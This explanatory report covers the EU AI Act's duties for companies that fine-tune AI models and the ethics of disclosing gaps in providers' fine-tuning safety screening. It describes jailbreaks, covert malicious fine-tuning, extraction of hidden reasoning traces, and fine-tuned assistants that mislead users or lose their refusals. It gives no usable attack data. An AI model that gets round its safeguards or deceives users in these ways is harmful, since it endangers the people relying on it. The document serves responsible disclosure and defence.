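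A customer that isn't a model provider can still have duties for its product under the EU's AI Act. The EU postponed several of these duties in July 2026, so older summaries often give the wrong dates. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists the banned practices, and its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page gives the timetable for models. The remaining dates come from two Mondaq legal updates, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* and *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*.

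| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation and deception | February 2025 |
| Duties of model providers | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| The same duties for models on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for uses such as employment, education and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
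| High-risk rules for products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The ban on manipulation is the rule most relevant to a customer that deliberately misleads its users. It covers harmful manipulation, so it may not apply to an assistant that mildly favours one brand of shampoo. Even if it did apply, an authority would have to discover the bias before it could enforce the ban.

The health company must already tell its users that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A company that breaks the transparency rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But users can't learn from a notice that the adviser is an AI whether someone fine-tuned it or whether it has become less cautious.

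If the app counts as a medical device covered by the high-risk rules, the company will need technical documentation, a formal conformity assessment and continuing risk management from August 2028. These duties come closest to legally requiring the kind of test that would expose the fault. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* adds that systems already in service on that date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. It could therefore matter whether another round of fine-tuning counts as such a change.

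An AI system may still count as high-risk if the company describes it vaguely. Under draft guidance the Commission published in May 2026, a system's intended purpose depends on its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Mondaq explains that the system counts as high-risk if these present it as broadly useful and don't exclude high-risk uses.

Whether the rules for high-risk uses apply to an insurer may depend on what it insures. Hacker and Holweg treat life and health insurance as high-risk uses, but not car insurance. A car insurer whose model wrongly singles out one district might therefore not be subject to these rules, although other laws, such as those against discrimination, could still apply.

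Some altered models will be retired before they have to comply with the rules. OpenAI's fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o shut down more than six months before the August 2027 deadline for older models, while Microsoft's can run for about two months after it.

### Who pays for the harm

The one-third threshold doesn't determine who owes compensation to an injured user. The European Commission's guidelines cover only the AI Act, not other EU laws, including those on liability. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a model becomes a "manufacturer" under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive and may have to pay for harm caused by a defect. They want both laws to use the same test for substantial modification. A company whose changes don't meet that test could still be liable under a country's negligence law.

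One proposal for finding out who was at fault is to keep a copy of the base model and test it alongside the modified one. Under this proposal, it is reasonable to attribute the problem to the customer's changes if the base model behaves well under standard conditions.

Comparing an altered model with its base model is a better test of responsibility for downloaded models than for hosted ones. On a fine-tuning service, the provider chooses much of the training method, and the same data can do far more damage under one method than another. A well-behaved base model therefore doesn't clear the provider of responsibility. Hacker and Holweg make an exception where a provider fails to warn customers about known limitations, and researchers have published evidence since 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. The comparison also becomes impossible if the provider has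 retired the base model and kept no copy.

Even a perfect comparison of the fine-tuned and base models may not let an individual user prove that fine-tuning caused the harm. Suppose fine-tuning corrected none of the base model's mistakes. Then 40 of the 120 people whom the health app wrongly reassures each month would have received the same bad advice from the base model, so the chance that fine-tuning caused any particular failure is 80 in 120, or two-thirds. If the failure rate had risen only from 2% to 3%, fine-tuning would still have misled 20 more people each month, but the chance that it caused any particular failure would be one-third, and no single user could show that it was the probable cause.

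## Should researchers publish ways in which these checks fail?

Much of what customers know about the limits of screening and release tests comes from researchers who tried to get past them and published the results. Publishing a weakness lets the provider fix it and helps customers judge how much to trust a passed test. It also gives other researchers attacks to test their defences against. Egler and colleagues, for instance, tested their auditing agent on attacks described in earlier papers. But malicious customers may also learn something new from the same papers.

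### When publication favours defence

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) compared how much a piece of research helps people who want to misuse a technology with how much it helps people who want to stop them. They were responding to an argument about GPT-2, a text generator. OpenAI held back its largest versions in 2019 for fear of misuse, and critics replied that openness makes everyone safer, as it usually does with software flaws.

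Shevlane and Dafoe objected that whether publication helps defenders depends on the field. Publishing a software flaw usually helps because the vendor can write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely and reaches users automatically. Publishing a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build better protection against nuclear weapons. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys.

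Publishing a result helps attackers less if many of them would find it without the paper. Testing a fine-tuning service takes only an account, a file and a little money, and customers can learn from each rejection, so a persistent customer would probably find a simple gap. Subtle gaps take more knowledge to find, and Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers, who gain least from a paper. They also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. Researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

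The risk of publishing also depends on how many readers could use the result. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply a method but not to invent it, a range of skill that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A fine-tuning service extends this zone to people with very little skill, because the provider does the training. Publishing the data is usually more dangerous than publishing the finding, because readers could simply upload a ready-made file, whereas with only a general description they would have to write and test the data themselves.

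For defenders, the main question is whether a fix exists and how easily it spreads. When the provider of a hosted service replaces its classifier, every later upload goes through the new one. The provider can also retest models that customers already use, which nobody can do for downloaded copies of an open-weight model. But a provider can fix only its own service. OpenAI can't repair Microsoft's screening, even where the two sell the same model.

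Some gaps have no quick fix. A provider can retrain a classifier that misses one kind of harmful text, but retraining won't help with examples that are harmful only in combination. Reliable audits for files containing such examples could take years to develop. Until then, detailed instructions for evading the checks would help attackers more than defenders. It is still worth publishing that the limit exists, so that providers know where better classifiers won't help and customers know not to rely on screening alone.

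Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would increase misuse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason was that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone, which nobody can patch. A fine-tuning check is software that one company runs, so research on its failures is closer to computer security than most of the research they had in mind. Their pessimism applies more to fraud committed with an altered model.

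They suggest that the same reasoning can apply to careless use as well as attacks. For fine-tuning, this favours being open about how models can lose their refusals by accident. Honest customers who learn that harmless data can weaken a model's refusals can test for it, and malicious customers have better methods anyway.

### Five ways to handle one finding

Suppose a researcher discovers that a provider's screening tool misses a class of harmful training data. The researcher has several options and can combine some of them.

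| Option | What defenders get | What attackers get |
|---|---|---|
| Private report only | The provider can work on a fix, but customers, other providers and other researchers learn nothing | Nothing new |
| Publication after a delay | The provider gets a head start, and everyone else learns later | Nothing until the delay ends |
| Results without data or code | Everyone learns that the gap exists and how large it is, but few can check the result | A hint about where to look |
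| Controlled access to data | Vetted researchers can also check the result and test defences | The same hint, and the data if it leaks |
| Full release | Anyone can check the result and test a defence | Material that is ready to use |

A rough way to compare these options is to multiply the number of people able to use the gap by the number of months it stays open. In an invented example, 10 of 100 would-be attackers would find the gap by themselves, 15 could use it after reading a general description, and 40 could use it if they had the data. The provider would take 24 months to notice and close the gap on its own, or three months once someone reported it.

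If the researcher stays silent, the exposure is 10 attackers for 24 months, or 240 attacker-months. If the researcher publishes everything at once, it is 40 attackers for 3 months, or 120 attacker-months, so even careless publication is better than silence. If the researcher reports the flaw privately and publishes after the fix, it is 10 attackers for 3 months, or 30 attacker-months.

The ranking changes when there is no quick fix. Suppose the provider would need 24 months to find a remedy alone, and 12 if other researchers worked on the problem. A private report then leaves the exposure at 10 × 24, or 240. Publishing the results without the data lowers it to 15 × 12, or 180, while full release raises it to 40 × 12, or 480. Full release would be better than withholding the data only if it produced a remedy in less than four and a half months. Giving the data to vetted researchers might speed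 up the work without adding many attackers, provided that somebody checks who is asking and the data doesn't leak.

A delay helps only if the provider uses it to fix the gap. In the example without a quick fix, waiting three months before full release protects people only briefly, because the gap is still open when the data comes out. The calculation also counts all attackers equally, although a single capable group might do more harm than the other 39 people.

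### What researchers and providers have done

Qi and colleagues planned to release their code but not all the data needed to repeat their 2023 experiments. They argued that the code added little risk, since ordinary fine-tuning already weakened refusals. That seems right, and withholding the data probably gave only modest protection, because a motivated person could write the ten examples needed. As far as they knew, none of their training data had triggered OpenAI's moderation, and it was useful for OpenAI to learn this before anyone else did.

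In *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), the researchers worked through OpenAI's external red-teaming programme, in which outsiders attack a system with the company's permission. They gave OpenAI more than 90 days' notice before publishing in June 2024. Only trusted commercial partners could fine-tune GPT-4 then, so other readers couldn't use the result. That protection was temporary, because OpenAI opened its newer model GPT-4o to fine-tuning in August. The paper came out too early to show whether the weakness was still there.

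In a third case, *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) disclosed a weakness to OpenAI on 17 January 2025 and followed with a formal report six days later. OpenAI acknowledged the weakness and paid a bounty on 21 February. OpenAI and Anthropic both confirmed that they understood the problem and gave permission to publish. Neither company's endorsed statement mentions a fix. The companies may have repaired the weakness, thought it minor, or had no quick remedy and seen no point in secrecy.

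The best recent example of a repair involves a different kind of flaw, which exposed models' hidden reasoning. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), a researcher named Green disclosed the original problem in May 2026, but the providers did not acknowledge any security implications. The paper's team later sent them full technical details and preliminary findings from public datasets, where it had found 182 passwords and other credentials. All the providers acknowledged this report, and the attacks then stopped working. The timing makes it likely, though not certain, that the report caused the change, and the leaked passwords may have persuaded providers who were not convinced by the earlier, more abstract warning.

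Some researchers don't notify providers. *ADVERSA* (2026) used prompts, not fine-tuning, to get past the safeguards of commercial models. It withheld the exact prompts, offered them to other researchers on request, and notified no provider, on the grounds that the general techniques were already public. This is a weak reason, because a provider may know about a technique without knowing how well it works on the current model, and sending an email takes little effort.

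Stanford HAI reported in its 2024 brief that some other researchers who had got past models' safeguards had published detailed descriptions of cyberattacks and links to real malicious websites. That was too much, because a paper can report how often a model gave harmful answers without printing the answers.

There is good evidence that disclosure leads to fixes in ordinary software. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which it greatly accelerated the release of patches. There are encouraging cases in AI as well. In late 2023, researchers found that GPT-3.5 could be made to reveal personal information from its training data. They worked with OpenAI to get this fixed before they announced it, according to OAIMA's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* (2025), a reposted news article. There is less evidence for fine-tuning checks. All three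 disclosures reached the provider in time, but none of them documents that the provider fixed the problem.

There is even less evidence of misuse. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, usually through the wording of a prompt. These cases show that dangerous people look for such methods, but they don't involve fine-tuning services or show that anyone learned a method from a research paper. Providers are in the best position to find out whether people misuse published methods, because they could count the uploads that match a method before and after the paper appeared.

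### Where a researcher can report a gap

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Some of the others run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

Whether a bounty covers a gap in fine-tuning checks may depend on what the company calls it. Six of the seven policies that mentioned data poisoning (tampering with training data) accepted reports about it, but only three of the eleven that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports about those. A gap in fine-tuning checks could count as either, because a customer who uploads harmful data is in a sense poisoning its own model, and the resulting model behaves much like a jailbroken one.

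Piao and colleagues also collected companies' reasons for excluding jailbreaks. Google's policy states that jailbreaks affect only the user's own session and that preventing them completely may be infeasible. The first reason is much weaker for fine-tuning, since one altered model can serve thousands of people who had no part in training it. The second does apply to the limits of screening, but it hardly justifies refusing a report, since a company can accept one without promising a fix.

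In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems. The bounty excludes jailbreaks and does not mention fine-tuning, but OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A classifier's failure to catch one class of data might qualify, but a proof that no tool can catch certain files by checking each example separately probably wouldn't, even though it could matter more.

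OpenAI also runs a private programme for biological risks and has doubled its top reward to $50,000. The reward is for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats OpenAI's whole set of test questions. The programme covers OpenAI's frontier models from GPT-5.6 onwards, not the older models that most of its fine-tuning customers use.

Private programmes can restrict what researchers publish. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so both have a stake in how companies treat outside testers. They report that the biological programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic require a non-disclosure agreement. Under Anthropic's terms, participants need its consent to discuss even resolved flaws elsewhere. A researcher who signs may expect only a delay but never be able to publish. In a newer Anthropic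 programme for cyber jailbreaks, researchers sign no such agreement, may publish once they have agreed on the timing, and may warn other affected companies.

A company may also ignore a report. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, with evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies may stay silent partly because they fear liability, since a written record of a known risk could later help someone sue. In the invented example, an ignored report leaves the exposure at 240 attacker-months, the same as if the researcher had not reported the flaw.

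In 2025 Shayne Longpre of MIT and researchers from more than a dozen institutions proposed a more orderly system. As Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) describes it, the plan has three parts:

- a standard report form, with rules of conduct for the people who look for flaws;
- legal and technical protection for researchers who follow those rules;
- a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass reports to every affected company and track what each one did.

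The centre would suit fine-tuning because two providers that screen data in similar ways may have the same gap. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that companies could subscribe to tags, so that Meta, for example, would automatically receive any report about one of its Llama models.

Part of this system now exists. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and found that only three allowed anonymous reports. The forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. Their own tool, FLARE-AI, produces one report that a researcher can send to several companies and agencies. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced the tool's release in July, when it was still a demonstration and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports. The developers have also deferred work on flaws that spread through fine-tuning. A researcher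 can describe such a flaw in the form, but would still have to work out which companies' products it affects.

### Protection for researchers who test in good faith

Testing a fine-tuning check usually means uploading data that the provider forbids. To the provider, the researcher looks just like a malicious customer, at least until the report arrives. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. A ban would be especially damaging here because the fine-tuned models stay on the provider's machines, so the researcher would lose the evidence along with the account.

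CyberScoop reports that in 2022 the US Department of Justice said it would no longer seek charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. That policy covers only criminal charges, so a company can still close a researcher's account or sue. It is also unclear whether a model that no longer refuses harmful requests counts as a security problem.

Companies can fill part of this gap with a safe harbour, a statement that they consider good-faith research authorised and won't take legal action over it. In January, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a version written for AI testing. A company has to adopt it before it protects anyone. Among the policies that Piao and colleagues studied, 67% of those that mentioned AI vulnerabilities had a safe-harbour clause, compared with 18% of the rest.

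Even a policy with such a clause may not cover the work. If the company excludes jailbreaks from its programme, a researcher can't be sure that the clause protects work on them. A safe harbour for testing also doesn't release anyone from a non-disclosure agreement. A cautious researcher would get written permission before uploading anything, as the *Covert Malicious Finetuning* team in effect did by joining OpenAI's programme. This makes the research safer, but it also lets the provider choose who tests its service.

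### Openness, restraint and a deadline

*Covert Malicious Finetuning* defends publication by arguing that the weakness exists whether or not anyone reports it, and that early disclosure makes later models safer. Criminals who find a gap have no reason to announce it, so if researchers keep quiet, honest customers may be the last to know. Companies also have an incentive to understate problems in products they sell, and published findings from outsiders are hard for them to ignore.

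Publishing a weakness can make it much more dangerous by increasing the number of people who can use it, although silence doesn't remove the weakness. Most of the benefits of publishing don't require a working attack. A customer deciding whether to trust a provider's screening needs to know what kind of data it misses and how often, but doesn't need a ready-made training file. Researchers who develop defences do need realistic test data, which is the best argument for controlled access.

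Restraint has the advantage that researchers can always publish more later but can't take back what they have already published. A method tested on an old, fairly weak model may work on a much more capable one next year. If a gap in the checks has no fix, even a careful summary shows attackers where to look, and they can exploit the gap for as long as the provider sells the service.

If researchers always waited for a remedy before publishing, though, the most serious gaps, those with no known remedy, would stay secret the longest. The provider could keep advertising a check it knew to be unreliable, and the people best able to invent a replacement wouldn't know one was needed. Secrecy also offers less protection if attackers can get a comparable model by altering open weights.

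When a screening tool misses a class of data, a reasonable compromise would be for the researcher to tell every affected provider and set a publication date, perhaps 90 days ahead. On that date the researcher would publish the kind of gap, its size and the providers' responses, whether or not a fix exists. Only vetted researchers would have access to the training data until the gap is closed. A provider could ask for more time and explain how it would use it, but it should not be able to postpone publication indefinitely.
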